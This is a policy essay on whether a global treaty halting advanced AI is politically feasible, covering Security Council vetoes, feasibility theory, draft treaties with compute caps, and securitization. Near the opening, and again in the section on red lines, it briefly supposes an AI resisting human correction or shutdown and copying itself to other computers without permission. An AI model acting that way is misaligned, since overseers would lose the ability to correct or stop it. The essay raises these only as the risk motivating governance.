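# The political feasibility of a global anti-AI regime

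## Who would have to agree, and what "politically feasible" means

A global anti-AI regime would be a set of binding, enforceable international rules that ban or halt the development of artificial intelligence above some level of capability. No such regime exists. The people who propose one mostly fear superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Critics often object that rival powers would never agree, without addressing the danger. Testing that objection requires knowing whose agreement the rules would need and what "politically feasible" means.

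The main fear is loss of control, meaning that humans could no longer correct, contain or shut down an advanced AI system. Engineers train today's systems on data and feedback rather than programming their behaviour line by line, so nobody can tell from the code what a system will do in a new situation. This matters little with a weak system, which people can switch off and retrain. A system that outperformed people at planning, persuasion and hacking might be able to stop them from doing so, and the harm would spread beyond the country that built it. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), attributes the danger to how little anyone understands the machines that companies are building. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from strategy that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive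 military advantage, a race for it raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control, which all the racers share. Many experts reject the premise, either because they think such systems are far off or because they expect engineers to keep control of them.

### What would count as an anti-AI regime

In international relations, a regime is a set of shared rules, not a government. *Structural causes and regime consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines regimes as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which actors' expectations converge in a given area. Principles are beliefs about how the world works, and here the principle would be that superintelligence endangers everyone, whoever builds it. Norms are general rights and duties, and the norm would be every state's duty not to build superintelligence or let its companies build it. Rules are specific commands and prohibitions,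 and one might cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Procedures are the accepted ways of making joint decisions, and they would settle who may move the cap and who may declare the halt over.

Because Krasner's definition includes expectations, a signed text that every government privately expects the others to break does not count as a regime. Scholars also disagree about whether regimes have much effect. Krasner found one school that dismisses them as ineffectual at best, on the grounds that power and interest decide what states do, and another that sees them as part of all international life. A third school thinks they matter only under particular conditions, chiefly when states acting individually produce a result none of them wants. Supporters of an anti-AI regime need at least this third view to be right, since they describe the race to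 superintelligence as that kind of situation.

Most existing AI law allows development subject to conditions. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how the European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on riskier applications and bans a few uses such as social scoring, while China's rules on generative AI restrict what chatbots may produce. A company that meets the conditions may build as powerful a model as it can. An anti-AI regime would withdraw that permission above some threshold, and a single company could not regain it through good conduct while the halt lasted. A slowdown would fall between the two, with development continuing at a limited pace.

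The Carnegie paper described a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping bodies with nobody in charge, as the more likely future, and expected neither a halt nor a single world body. In 2023 three founders of OpenAI had proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. According to the paper, the search for one institution had faded within a year. A patchwork may work well enough for technical standards or scientific assessments, but it suits a halt badly because developers could move to a single capable country outside the rules.

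### The Security Council and its vetoes

The United Nations Security Council is the only body that can bind nearly every state at once. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the other ten serve two-year terms. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine votes for any decision and, except on procedural matters, the agreement of all five permanent members. A vote against by any of the five is therefore a veto, but in practice an abstention is not, so a permanent member can let a resolution it dislikes pass.

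The Council has broad powers if nine members vote in favor and no permanent member vetoes. Under Article 39 it determines whether a threat to the peace exists, and it has read that phrase broadly enough to apply it, in 2014, to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Article 40 lets it call for provisional measures while it considers the case. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting off trade, transport and communications, and Article 42 covers military action. Under Article 25, UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, even if they were not on the Council when it made them.

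The Council has used these powers more than once to set general rules for all states without a treaty. Resolution 1373, passed less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, obliged every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliged every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, pass laws to that effect and guard the relevant materials. Both resolutions passed unanimously, although some governments complained that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for the rest of the world.

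They are weaker precedents for an AI halt than they look. Both were aimed at terrorists and smugglers, whom no permanent member wished to protect as a class, and Resolution 1540 did not affect those members' own nuclear arsenals. A resolution against superintelligence would fall hardest on permanent members. Once it passed, the Council could threaten sanctions or force against a small country that built a forbidden system, but China or the United States could veto any such measure against itself.

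Security Council members have so far avoided rules on AI. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security with the support of Denmark, France and Greece. France was the only permanent member to support it. According to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, the statement took no position on AI governance, and its careful wording reflected a division among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in the subject.

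### A treaty that begins with two

Most proposals start with the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan for a deal among all major powers in which those two would agree to a "verified slowdown" and spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Please don’t win the AI race*, goes further, describing a moratorium that would begin as a treaty between the two countries and later widen into a global accord, with time in between to build an agency that can monitor research.

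A treaty binds only the states that join it, but it needs no one else's consent, so Russia, for instance, could not stop Washington and Beijing from signing one. A Security Council resolution can bind every state, though any of the five permanent members can veto it. The two can also work in sequence. Resolution 1540 reinforced weapons treaties that most states had joined long before, and a Council resolution could similarly extend an American-Chinese treaty to the rest of the world, if by then the other three permanent members had no strong reason to object.

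So the five permanent members matter unequally. American companies build the most capable models and Chinese companies are their nearest rivals, so a halt that left out either country would achieve little. Britain, France and Russia have no AI industry on that scale, but each could obstruct a treaty by hosting the data centres it had closed elsewhere, hiring the researchers, or vetoing sanctions against another country that did either. In March 2024, for example, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, even though it had voted for those sanctions. Other states matter too, such as the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, but none of them can veto a Security Council resolution.

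### What makes an outcome feasible

Philosophers have studied feasibility closely only since the 2000s. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's much-discussed *Political Feasibility* starts from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. It divides the obstacles into two kinds. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and of nature, make an outcome impossible. Soft constraints, such as economic interests, institutions and culture, make it less likely, and people can sometimes weaken them.

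Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, adds that some hard constraints are temporary. A builder who has exhausted every source of money and labour cannot finish a bridge this year, even if finishing it becomes possible later. For an AI halt, the clearest candidate for such a constraint is the lack of a way to verify that other parties are complying. If no method could reveal a hidden training run, a verified halt would be impossible until somebody developed one, however willing governments were. Under this classification, rivalry, profit and distrust are soft constraints, even when they look immovable.

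The philosopher David Wiens doubts that the line is so clear. He argues that money, institutions and motivation are also finite, so they set hard limits too, and that two goals that are each attainable may not be attainable together. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that an economic or institutional obstacle can be hard in one case and soft in another, and that one should ask whether a single goal is feasible before asking about the whole list. Silva's reply seems right as a matter of definition, but Wiens's worry still applies to diplomacy, because the governments that would have to negotiate a halt also bargain with each other over trade, territory and arms, and they can't use the same concession twice.

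An outcome also has to be accessible, meaning that some agent can bring it about, and stable, meaning that it would then last. Lawford-Smith notes that a question about feasibility always involves a length of time, even when nobody states one. A three-month halt and a twenty-year halt are different outcomes. The longer one has to survive changes of government, as well as cheaper chips and better algorithms, which make a forbidden system easier to build each year.

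Within the bounds of the possible, feasibility comes in degrees. Lawford-Smith writes this as

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

where SF(O) is the degree of feasibility of an outcome O, and P(O | max A) is the probability of O given the best action that an agent has available. The formula leaves out whether the agent is likely to choose that action. This is deliberate. If a person's reluctance made an act infeasible, anyone could escape a duty by not wanting to do it.

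Southwood's *The feasibility issue* restates a closely related account that he and Geoffrey Brennan proposed in 2007, in which an outcome is feasible for an agent, or a set of agents, if they would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. In one of his examples, the Australian government could process and resettle refugees onshore if it tried, though it is strongly disposed not to try. In the other, it could not eradicate recreational drugs however hard it tried. An AI halt resembles both cases. The largest training runs need enormous computing resources, which *Please don't win the AI race* considers lucky for enforcement, and a government trying to stop them at home would face a small number of companies and buildings. Stopping every clever researcher with a modest budget would look much more like trying to eradicate drugs.

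### "If they all tried"

The test of whether a real attempt would succeed runs into trouble when several agents have to act together. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, gives the example of everyone on Earth touching their own nose next Tuesday. Nearly all would succeed if they all tried, so the test rates this as highly feasible, and more so than a football team's carrying out a plan to score, which is plainly wrong. The test would also make an AI halt look easy, because much of a halt consists in not doing something, and governments and companies would mostly manage that if they all sincerely tried. It leaves out the difficulty of getting them all to try at once.

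The forum post *An easy coordination problem* comes close to this mistake. It notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, all say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity, and asks what would stop them if they talked and decided on a mutual pause. The question is fair, because four people who can call one another are much better placed to coordinate than several billion strangers. But it assumes they would reach a shared decision, which critics say will never happen, and it leaves out the Chinese companies and both governments.

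Lawford-Smith's remedy is to assess feasibility for one agent at a time, counting everyone's motivation as a constraint except that agent's own. Her example is emigration from North Korea. Lifting the restrictions on leaving is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un, but taking in North Korean immigrants is not very feasible for Australia, because that depends on Kim. A global halt is likewise more feasible for the United States or China than for Britain. Either of the two could stop its own companies and then put pressure on the other, whereas Britain would have to persuade both. None of the five can treat its own unwillingness as proof that a halt cannot happen.

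Still, whether a halt could come about depends partly on whether the relevant agents are willing to attempt one. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* criticizes accounts that assume an attempt because they miss whatever keeps those agents from trying. Stemplowska accounts for motivation without excusing everyone who lacks it. She asks whether any conceivable incentive would bring the agent to try, and whether the agent would then be likely to succeed. If both are true, the agent is unwilling rather than unable. The test is easy to pass because the incentive need not be one that anybody can actually offer. For governments, it suggests a narrower and more practical question about which changes in what they believe, fear or stand to gain would lead them to try, and whether those changes could occur.

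### Unlikely now, or infeasible

A global anti-AI regime could therefore be feasible even if no great power is about to agree to it. Southwood thinks Australia could feasibly invade Tuvalu, for example, though it almost certainly won't. States may also accept later what they reject now. Lawford-Smith notes that people once had reason to ask whether abolishing slavery was feasible, and it was later abolished. Such examples are drawn from successes, and many hopeful schemes of the same period failed. They show that present resistance doesn't make a proposal infeasible, but we can't use them to estimate the chances of an AI agreement.

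People also use "feasible" for different purposes. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, distinguishes between using feasibility claims to predict an outcome, to compare options, to assign blame for failure, and to judge which proposals deserve discussion. An official who calls a halt infeasible may only be predicting that it won't happen, but listeners may take this as a reason to stop discussing the idea.

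The belief that a halt to AI is politically infeasible can help make it so. Current Affairs' *Ignore all arguments about what is politically feasible* (2019) argues that the Green New Deal could not pass the US Senate partly because senators gave up before the fight began. The free-market Mises Daily's *Pessimism and Prospect*, an excerpt from a 1971 book, similarly criticizes economists who help keep "politically impossible" reforms impossible by not speaking up for them. With AI, a government that thought a halt was hopeless would not draft terms, fund research on verification or sound out its rival, so it would have no proposal ready when a crisis made leaders receptive. The rival would see this lack of preparation and conclude that a halt was hopeless too.

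Optimism cannot remove obstacles that exist whatever people believe, and Southwood cites the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century as a warning about plans that ignore institutions and human motives. Some opponents of a halt think it faces such obstacles. The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a pause would need four conditions that do not hold: the game continues indefinitely, compliance is verifiable, pausing is rational for each player, and uncertainty favours caution. Without them, it says, no self-preserving actor can choose to pause, however dangerous that actor thinks superintelligence is. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* stresses the spread of knowledge. It recounts that when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, Anthropic noted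 that others could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems.

These are serious arguments, but "impossible" overstates them. None of the post's four conditions is a law of logic or nature. Whether parties can verify compliance depends on technology and how much access they grant, and whether a pause is rational depends on payoffs that beliefs, threats and side-payments can change. The Australian case concerns one government acting on one company, which is quite different from rules that also cover rivals. The critics do show that persuading leaders of the danger may not be enough. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats whether leaders will believe in the danger as the main open question and presents a halt as realistic once they do, but it also concedes that some states might press on regardless and that a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement.

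### Four tests

*Designing Politically Feasible Solutions* examines the minimum that any proposal needs to be adopted and then to work in practice. Adding a question about motive before these two and one about stability after them gives four tests for an anti-AI regime.

1. Would the powers want it? Each government would have to prefer a world in which everyone stops, itself included, to the race it expects otherwise.
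2. Would they adopt it? Governments that want the same end can still fail to agree on terms, or fail to get them past a legislature or a veto.
3. Would they comply with it? Signatories would have to stop their own companies and secret programmes, and believe that the others had done so.
4. Would they keep it? The rules would have to outlast new leaders, new technology and the temptation to be first out.

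A regime would have to pass all four tests, so the risks of failure accumulate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it had a 70 per cent chance of passing each test, given that it had passed the earlier ones. Its chance of passing all four would be about 24 per cent. If the powers were certain to want the regime and nothing else changed, that chance would rise only to about 34 per cent. In reality, the odds on one test probably affect the odds on others, because governments look ahead. A government that expects its rival to cheat has little reason to want the rules, so a better way of catching cheats could raise the odds on the first test as well as the third.

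## What the regime would forbid, and what the powers would give up

Whether a government would want an anti-AI regime depends on what it would have to give up. Published proposals range from a short list of forbidden uses to a worldwide ban on large models, which would require governments to give up far more. A government that would refuse the strictest version might sign the mildest with little debate.

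### What there is to lose

American companies have the largest commercial stakes. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion in late September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. Both reports rest on anonymous sources. Four technology companies planned $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), and Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet have since raised their plans. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, took $89 billion from data-centre customers in one quarter, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96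 billion and crushes estimates* (2026).

A ban on new training would affect these sums unevenly. The revenue comes from existing models, and much of it could continue if the ban still let people use them. Much of the investment is a bet on demand for better models, so its value would fall as soon as investors believed the ban would hold.

The military stakes are harder to measure because superintelligence does not exist. Hunt (2026), a former British minister, argues for a moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, but concedes that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage from the technology. The United States would mainly give up its lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone,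 the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. China would give up the chance to overtake the United States. Britain, France and Russia would lose less, since none of them was likely to develop superintelligence first.

Governments would also forgo scientific and medical advances, and nobody can say which ones. How much they would give up overall depends on what the regime forbids.

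### Red lines

The 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits for AI, with robust enforcement. It lists dangers, including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children, but doesn't specify what the limits should be. Governments would have to set them, and by early October 2026 they had reached no such agreement.

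Governments give up little when they draw a red line around a use of AI that none of them wants. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and neither gave up a plan it cared about. Scher and colleagues suggest, as an early step towards a fuller treaty, that the two also promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. Each would then give up a real military option. But companies could still train models as powerful as they liked, so red lines of this kind fall short of an anti-AI regime. They also barely affect economic growth, medical research or company revenue.

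A red line on behaviour could require the powers to give up much more. If governments forbade any system capable of copying itself to other computers without permission, a developer could not promise in advance to comply, because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. If governments insisted on such a promise, the red line would in effect halt the training of new models. If they only tested finished models, developers would sometimes build a forbidden system before anyone discovered what it could do.

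### A conditional prohibition

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

On paper, a government would give up nothing it has today. Its companies could still sell every current product, and its hospitals and armed forces could still use them. It would give up one class of future system, and the signatories dispute that this is a loss. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that it is in no state's interest for anyone to build an uncontrollable technology that would strip every state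 of its sovereignty. Hunt similarly argues that armed forces could lose control of their own systems as they build more AI into them.

The argument that a government gives up nothing of value by renouncing superintelligence works only on people who accept that nobody can control it. An official who expects the country's own engineers to keep control would see renunciation as surrendering the largest military and economic advantage on offer. Two governments could therefore disagree widely about how much they would give up under the same clause.

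The statement also doesn't say who would certify that its condition of scientific consensus had been met, or whether "the public" means one country's or the whole world's. It gives companies no way to tell which training runs are too large. Scher and colleagues present their own treaty as one way to put the prohibition into practice. Because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce superintelligence, they add a duty not to permit activities that materially advance towards it. That clause extends the prohibition to work that companies are doing now, and requires most of the sacrifices that the short statement avoids.

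### A verified slowdown

The slowdown that Axios reported on in July 2026 is proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes, year by year, what the group would like the United States and China to do. According to the group's announcement, *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the two governments do nothing decisive and in 2040 if they follow the plan.

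The central measure is a ceiling on AI capabilities, which the two governments would raise at the same rate and the same time for both countries, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario. Below the ceiling, today's companies could keep training models and selling them worldwide, using data centres that each side could audit. In the scenario, the push for more capable systems begins in the early 2030s. The ceiling stops rising in the middle of the decade, when AI systems match the best human experts, and those systems work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people want it to. Superintelligence follows in about 2040. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause may continue indefinitely, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

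The authors don't propose a longer delay from the start because they expect the deal to weaken over time. Arms control agreements lapse, a hidden project would slowly make progress, and cheaper chips would let more people do dangerous training. *Introducing Plan A* adds that a longer delay would also mean more accumulated risk from other problems, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help to solve.

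Plan A also limits secrecy. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models but keep secret the weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that leaked weights would speed up covert projects and make misuse easier. For the same reasons, from the end of 2030 Plan A would ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Existing ones would stay in circulation.

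By ordinary standards the economy would not slow at all. The scenario has output growing by about 85 per cent in 2032–33, and only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Governments then cap growth at one doubling a year, for military reasons. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. If they start out equal, the ratio between them after ten years is

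(2.5 / 2)^10 ≈ 9.3

and a country nine times richer than its rival could easily crush it. These forecasts lie far outside anything on record, and a finance minister would be unwise to plan on them. But if they are too high, the growth that the slowdown postpones is smaller as well.

The United States would mainly lose exclusivity. Its companies could keep growing, but once they had published their methods, any rival with enough chips could build a comparable model, which would reduce the profits that investors expect. Its armed forces would have no better AI than China's. China would give up its chance of a surprise lead, and since most open-weight models are Chinese, the ban on new ones would mainly affect its companies. Both countries would have to wait about ten years, by the project's own dates, for whatever superintelligence might bring.

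*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling its hardest questions. In the post's example, a company finds a way for models to learn on the job from small amounts of data. The discovery would be worth a fortune, but it would defeat the plan's safety checks, which rely on studying a model before release, because the model could pick up new abilities afterwards. A government can't fully judge what it would give up under a ceiling if it doesn't know who will decide when to raise it.

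### An enforced halt

Scher and colleagues set out a halt in much more detail, as a draft treaty with fifteen articles and a commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian group whose researchers also wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their draft sets these limits on training, measured in arithmetic operations:

- No one may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
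- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- People may go on running models that predate the treaty, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

Developers have already trained models that exceed the main cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The cap is low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because better methods produce more capable models from the same computation every year.

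The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic rate of use they perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so the time they need to reach each threshold is

10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7 days

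10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about 2 years.

A small laboratory could reach the supervised range on its own chips within a week, but anyone trying to reach the forbidden range in secret would have to run the same chips nonstop for two years.

Caps on computation alone would not work for long, because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and so fall below the cap. The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over many scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. If the treaty's technical body prohibited a line of research outright, governments could not fund it, publish it or let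 anyone teach it. The authors think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, could continue, and the technical body could let projects in medicine or self-driving vehicles exceed the training cap.

Any state could join, but the United States and China would govern the treaty as the initial members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and could amend the treaty without the other parties' consent. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and France could neither change nor veto that rule unless the Executive Council admitted it as a member. The proposal acknowledges that France and the other permanent members of the UN Security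 Council will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. It leaves the Executive Council's later membership to negotiation.

The treaty has no end date. The proposal suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research had a record of success over many years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and controls on misuse were strong, and that this could take decades.

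They acknowledge that the halt would mean forgoing beneficial capabilities, giving up the American technological lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and opening some routes to authoritarian abuse. It would affect companies severely but unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic could still sell access to their existing models, but much of the reason for spending $725 billion a year on capital would disappear. Nvidia could not design more efficient AI chips, and it could not count on rising sales because the council could cap annual production. Armed forces could keep using existing systems but could not replace them with more capable general-purpose ones.

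Nobody could lawfully train a successor as large as the best existing models, and the cap on further training would limit how far owners could update the models they already have. A model that is useful in 2027 might be rather out of date by 2040.

### A ban without an end date

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a stricter draft that uses the same figure of 10^24 operations. It would forbid states to allow the deployment, possession or use of larger systems, as well as their development, for civilian or military purposes. It would also ban human-level AI, however much computation it takes. These bans would last indefinitely unless a new international agency raised or lifted the cap, which it could do if it had compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely.

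In 2023 few models were that large, so the rule would mostly have restrained future work. Today it would shut down products that hundreds of companies and government departments have built into their daily operations. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose most of their revenue, since their main products almost certainly exceed the cap, and military and scientific work that relies on models of that size would stop. Miotti's proposal includes a duty to share the benefits of safe AI worldwide, but the cap would greatly reduce those benefits.

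Governments could make a ban harder to reverse by destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues say the main advantage is that a country that wanted to break out of the ban might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decide against destruction because they think governments can track chips well enough to keep the benefits of using them. A government that doubts this would have to choose between a weaker halt and a much more expensive one.

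### Does any such rule give up too much?

Critics say these proposals would sacrifice large benefits, protect today's leading companies, and require worldwide surveillance. Supporters usually reply that narrow AI and existing systems would stay in use. That is a good reply to the claim that a halt means going back to life without AI. Kokotajlo thinks that even if progress stopped at today's capabilities, AI's effects over the next twenty years would rival those of the internet, as businesses learned to use the systems they already have.

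It does much less to answer the complaint about future benefits. *Introducing Plan A* imagines cures for cancer by 2035 from systems at the level of top human experts, which the MIRI draft would forbid. Anyone who believes that forecast has to count the delayed cures against a halt, and the delay could mean millions of deaths. Supporters of a halt can answer that cures won't help patients if humanity goes extinct, but the strength of that answer depends on how likely extinction is. Kokotajlo wants the growth. He told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people must avoid the risks if they are to enjoy the abundance. But he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments follow his plan.

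Entrenchment is a stronger objection than supporters tend to admit. Under the MIRI draft, companies that trained large models before the deadline could keep selling them, while newcomers could not lawfully train anything as large. Some competition would survive because many large models are already open-weight, but those models would also date from before the deadline. Plan A handles this better because its shared ceiling lets others catch up. It projects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's computing power. The essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends Plan A, concedes that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban on open-weight models but drop the rule that companies must publish their methods, which would leave power more concentrated than before.

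The same essay responds to the charge of surveillance by comparing the chip rules with American controls on addictive medicines. Factories, buyers and storage sites would register and submit to inspection, and most people would never notice. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, so people with cheaper computers do not own one. Training a frontier model on ordinary devices would take some 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could organise in secret. The author guesses that the rules would add a few per cent to the price of AI chips, and notes that the Trump administration already introduced customer checks and security rules for chip sales in January 2026. If consumer device production grew much faster than it does now, however, governments might have to tax the devices or require designs that cannot train AI.

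This is a fair defence of Plan A, but it doesn't apply to the MIRI draft, which restricts research as well as chips. Under it, officials might interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse for liberty, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a reason to accept some intrusion, but it doesn't show that governments would use the new powers only for AI. The importance of the objection also varies by country. In the United States, limits on publishing and teaching would run into constitutional protections for speech, and the courts have never settled whether the government may classify privately produced nuclear information. In China and Russia, fear of foreign inspectors is likely to matter more than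 fear of domestic ones.

### What the powers could offer one another

Negotiators can make each of these designs easier for a reluctant government to accept, most easily by granting exemptions. The MIRI draft allows special treatment for medical technology and less intrusive monitoring at military and intelligence sites. The draft acknowledges that such differences could damage the agreement if other parties thought them unfair. Military exemptions are the most tempting, but also the most dangerous to the regime, because each side would expect the other to cheat in its military data centres.

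Benefit sharing works best on countries that are unlikely to lead. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which affirms that peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all its members. The MIRI draft offers a similar reason to join, since only members could own large clusters of AI chips, and sales to outsiders would be refused by default. Plan A is more generous, offering other states data centres on their territory, access to the best permitted models and a share of the wealth that AI produces if they accept the rules. That might suit Britain or France better than a race in which they could end up buying everything from an American company on that company's terms. But promises to share benefits are hard to make credible, because much of the reward lies ten or more years away and the country that controls the technology could refuse to hand it over.

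Bargaining between the United States and China is harder because one of them is ahead, and a lead cannot be divided between them as money can. Plan A would compensate China with access to American methods and time to catch up, and *Introducing Plan A* argues that an enforced tie favours a country that is losing. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing, however, would be unlikely to accept a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage, because it would see the deal as containment.

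Friedman is right that a shared danger does not settle who gets what, but how much Washington would lose depends on what its lead is worth. Washington would lose little by giving up a six-month lead if the winner would probably lose control of what it built. If the lead is several years and American engineers would stay in control, no plausible amount of Chinese compensation could replace it. China could also offer compensation outside AI, such as trade concessions or restraint over territory, though American politicians might find it hard to defend giving up AI secrets for better trade terms.

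Plan A contains one provision that partly protects the leader. Kokotajlo wants the two countries to destroy data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses, so that both return roughly to where they started and neither can use the pause to prepare a faster race. The United States still could not take back the methods it had given away. At 2026 rates of spending, the provision would also put hundreds of billions of dollars at risk for each year of construction.

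Governments would also have to buy off opponents at home. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Constitution would require the government to pay for any private chips it took for public use. They also note that an international centre founded in 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, and suggest similar incentives for AI researchers who lose their jobs. A great power could easily afford salaries for a few tens of thousands of people. Fully compensating the shareholders of the chip and cloud companies would be a major expense, and they have more influence in Washington than the researchers do.

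| Design | What it forbids | What stays allowed | Main costs to the powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Particular uses or behaviours, still to be agreed | Nearly all development | Some military options; more if a line on behaviour blocks training |
| Conditional prohibition | Superintelligence, until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | All current products; the boundary is unclear | The hope of a decisive advantage |
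| Verified slowdown (Plan A) | Systems above a shared, rising ceiling; new open-weight models after 2030 | Training and sales below the ceiling; superintelligence from about 2040 | The American lead, company secrets, about ten years' delay |
| Enforced halt (MIRI draft) | Training above 10^24 operations; research that advances general AI | Existing models, smaller training runs, specialised AI | Future general-purpose systems, much of the value of new investment, some freedom of research |
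| Indefinite ban | Building, owning or using any system above the cap | Small systems only | Most current AI revenue, plus present military and scientific uses |

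## What it takes for a state to treat a danger as existential

Under the stricter designs for an anti-AI regime, the United States and China would give up technology that their armed forces and investors badly want. Governments rarely make such sacrifices in ordinary politics, but they make larger ones when they believe survival is at stake. In 2020 many of them shut schools, closed borders and told people to stay at home. Scholars of international relations have a theory of how an issue comes to justify such measures, which helps explain why officials who agree that advanced AI is dangerous can still draw opposite conclusions.

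### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, the size of a danger does not decide how governments treat it. Road accidents kill far more people than terrorism in most countries, but only terrorism has led governments to detain suspects without trial. Officials handle road safety as an ordinary political issue, under normal rules and in public debate. Securitization takes an issue outside those rules by presenting it as an urgent threat to survival, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains.

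The American invasion of Iraq shows the steps. In 2002 President George W. Bush claimed that Iraqi weapons of mass destruction threatened the United States. In the theory's terms, Bush was the securitizing actor and the United States was the referent object, the thing that must survive. Congress and the voters were the audience. Most of them accepted the claim, and that October Congress authorised the use of force, which was the exceptional measure. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. The securitization had still succeeded, because success means only that the actor persuaded the audience (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*). A true warning can therefore fail if the audience does not accept it.

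E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* describes the claim that something is an existential threat as a speech act, like making a promise or naming a ship, because saying the words changes something. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver under which the understanding of the threat must be shared within a political community, so a president's private fear of superintelligence would not count as securitization.

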